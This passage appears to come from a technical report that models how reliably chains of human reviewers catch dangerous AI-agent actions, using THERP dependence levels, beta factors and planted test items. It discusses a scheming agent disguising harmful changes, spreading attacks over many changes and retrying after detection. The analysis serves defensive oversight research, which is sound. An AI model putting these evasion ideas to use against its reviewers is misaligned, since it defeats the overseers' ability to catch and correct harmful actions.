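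Adding auditors helped despite this dependence. Combining three auditors after 30 minutes each gave a score of 39.0% for major flaws, compared with 25.2% for one auditor after 90 minutes. The combined score assumes that somebody can pick out the correct diagnosis from several competing ones, and the auditors' confidence was of little help in doing so.

An analyst who is worried about the third reviewer can still use THERP by choosing a different dependence level for each step. High dependence for the second reviewer and complete dependence for the third gives .055 for the original chain, the same as giving the third no credit. For equipment, engineers can also use the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions as a standard treatment of common-cause failure. In its simplest form, a fixed share of each component's failures disables all the components at once. If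 half of each reviewer's misses were shared by all the reviewers, the chain would miss at least 5% of dangerous actions however many reviewers it had. For long chains, the beta factor is probably a safer default than repeating "high" at every step.

### Items shaped to pass review

THERP covers people who mean well and sometimes fail. Its error probabilities describe ordinary work, such as checking valve positions, where no one is trying to get an error past the inspector. A person attacking an AI system, or an AI system working against its overseers, may look for an action that reviewers will approve.

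Some safety cases already plan for this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on people to judge arguments between AI systems. The main risk it addresses is a system that produces harmful output exactly where the judges can't catch it. The sketch therefore assumes that every error has the worst possible result, and argues that the system is safe because a few such errors couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome. Barrett and colleagues assume an agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many changes. They concede that a well-disguised change would get past both reviewers, however independent they were, and leave that risk to automated checks.

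Shenoy and colleagues found that auditors identified fewer of the planted flaws when the person planting them could choose which experiments to attack, though they describe this result as suggestive.

Suppose that 30% of the dangerous actions an attacker prepares are disguised well enough to fool every reviewer, and the rest are ordinary. With high dependence among the reviewers on the ordinary ones, the chain misses .30 + .70 × .030 = .32 of all the dangerous actions. Making the reviewers fully independent would only lower this to .30. THERP allows a separate branch for the disguised actions, with complete dependence, but nearly all of the risk then comes from the 30% figure, which depends on the attacker's skill and can't be derived from any dependence level.

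Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a .030 chance of passing and nothing happens to an attacker who gets caught, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 46%. If the organisation shuts the attacker out after the first detection, the chance of any success stays at .030, because the first attempt has to succeed. In the robot manufacturer's case, a confirmed detection of scheming suspends the agent and quarantines its earlier code. Such a rule can reduce the risk more than adding another reviewer, but it isn't part of a dependence calculation for a single item.

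For determined attackers, the effort an attack takes may be a better measure than a miss rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates how long users would need to spend looking for weaknesses in a system's safeguards, and uses the estimate to model how much the system adds to existing risk. The five levels are better suited to an AI agent's accidents and unplanned errors than to such attacks.

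### Estimating the weight from planted items

An organisation that tests its reviewers with planted items can use the results to estimate a weight of its own. Both reviewers have to see every planted item, even if the first would normally have stopped it. Suppose the organisation plants 200 items and each reviewer misses 10% of them. The table gives the expected results.

| Dependence level | Second reviewer's misses among the 20 items the first missed | Second reviewer's misses among the 180 items the first caught |
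|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 18 |
| Low | 2.9 | 17.1 |
| Moderate | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| High | 11 | 9 |
| Complete | 20 | 0 |

The weight is the difference between the miss rates in the two columns. Under high dependence, it is 11/20 − 9/180 = .50. Yang and Park's formula gives the same value when the basic error probability is .1.

A test of this size can distinguish high dependence from low. If the organisation concludes "high" whenever the second reviewer misses seven or more of the 20, it will be wrong about 2% of the time whether the true level is high or low. The test can hardly distinguish low from moderate. Even with the best dividing line, which is to conclude "moderate" at four or more misses, the organisation would mistake low for moderate 33% of the time and moderate for low 30% of the time. To reduce both errors to 5%, it would need about 230 first misses, and so about 2,300 planted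 items. Harder items wouldn't help much. If reviewers missed half of them, first misses would be more common, but the second reviewer's miss rates at the two levels would be closer together, and the organisation would need about 2,500 items.

The estimate is also imprecise. If the second reviewer misses 3 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional miss rate runs from .03 to .38, which is compatible with any weight from zero to .31. Because the decision about the three-person chain changed at a weight of .24, this result would not be enough to show that the chain meets the 1-in-100 limit.

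It would be useful to have a third reviewer check the same 200 items. Under high dependence, about 11 items would get past the first two reviewers. The third would miss about 6 of these if THERP's rule holds, but 10 or 11 if nearly all of them are items that every reviewer misses. Treating nine or more misses as a sign of the second case would give the wrong answer about 7% of the time when the first case is true and 2% of the time when the second is. For a long chain, which of these cases is true matters more than whether dependence is low or moderate.

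The choice of planted items affects the estimate of dependence. Suppose half the items are easy, with a miss rate of .02, half are hard, with a miss rate of .18, and the reviewers are independent on each kind. The overall miss rate is .10, but the second reviewer misses 16% of what the first missed, which implies a weight of .07, slightly above low dependence. An organisation that planted only easy items would find no dependence. The planted mix therefore needs to resemble the dangerous items the organisation expects, and the organisation should report the results for each type separately. For deliberate attacks, it needs people who try to get items past the reviewers, and the estimate will apply only to attackers of about the same skill.

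*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tests whether automated gates for agents' actions make the same errors. It compares six of these gates, or layers, in all fifteen possible pairs on cases that they should have blocked. An organisation could add its human reviewers to such a test as further layers.

Barrett and colleagues propose a trial in which one group of reviewers sees the agent's explanation of each change and another doesn't. They would record how many faults each group catches and whether the catch rate falls as reviewers work through more changes. If at least two people in each group examined every change, the same trial could also give a weight for each group. A much lower weight in the group that didn't see the explanation would be evidence that the explanation had misled reviewers in the same way, and that hiding it makes the second reviewer a better backup.
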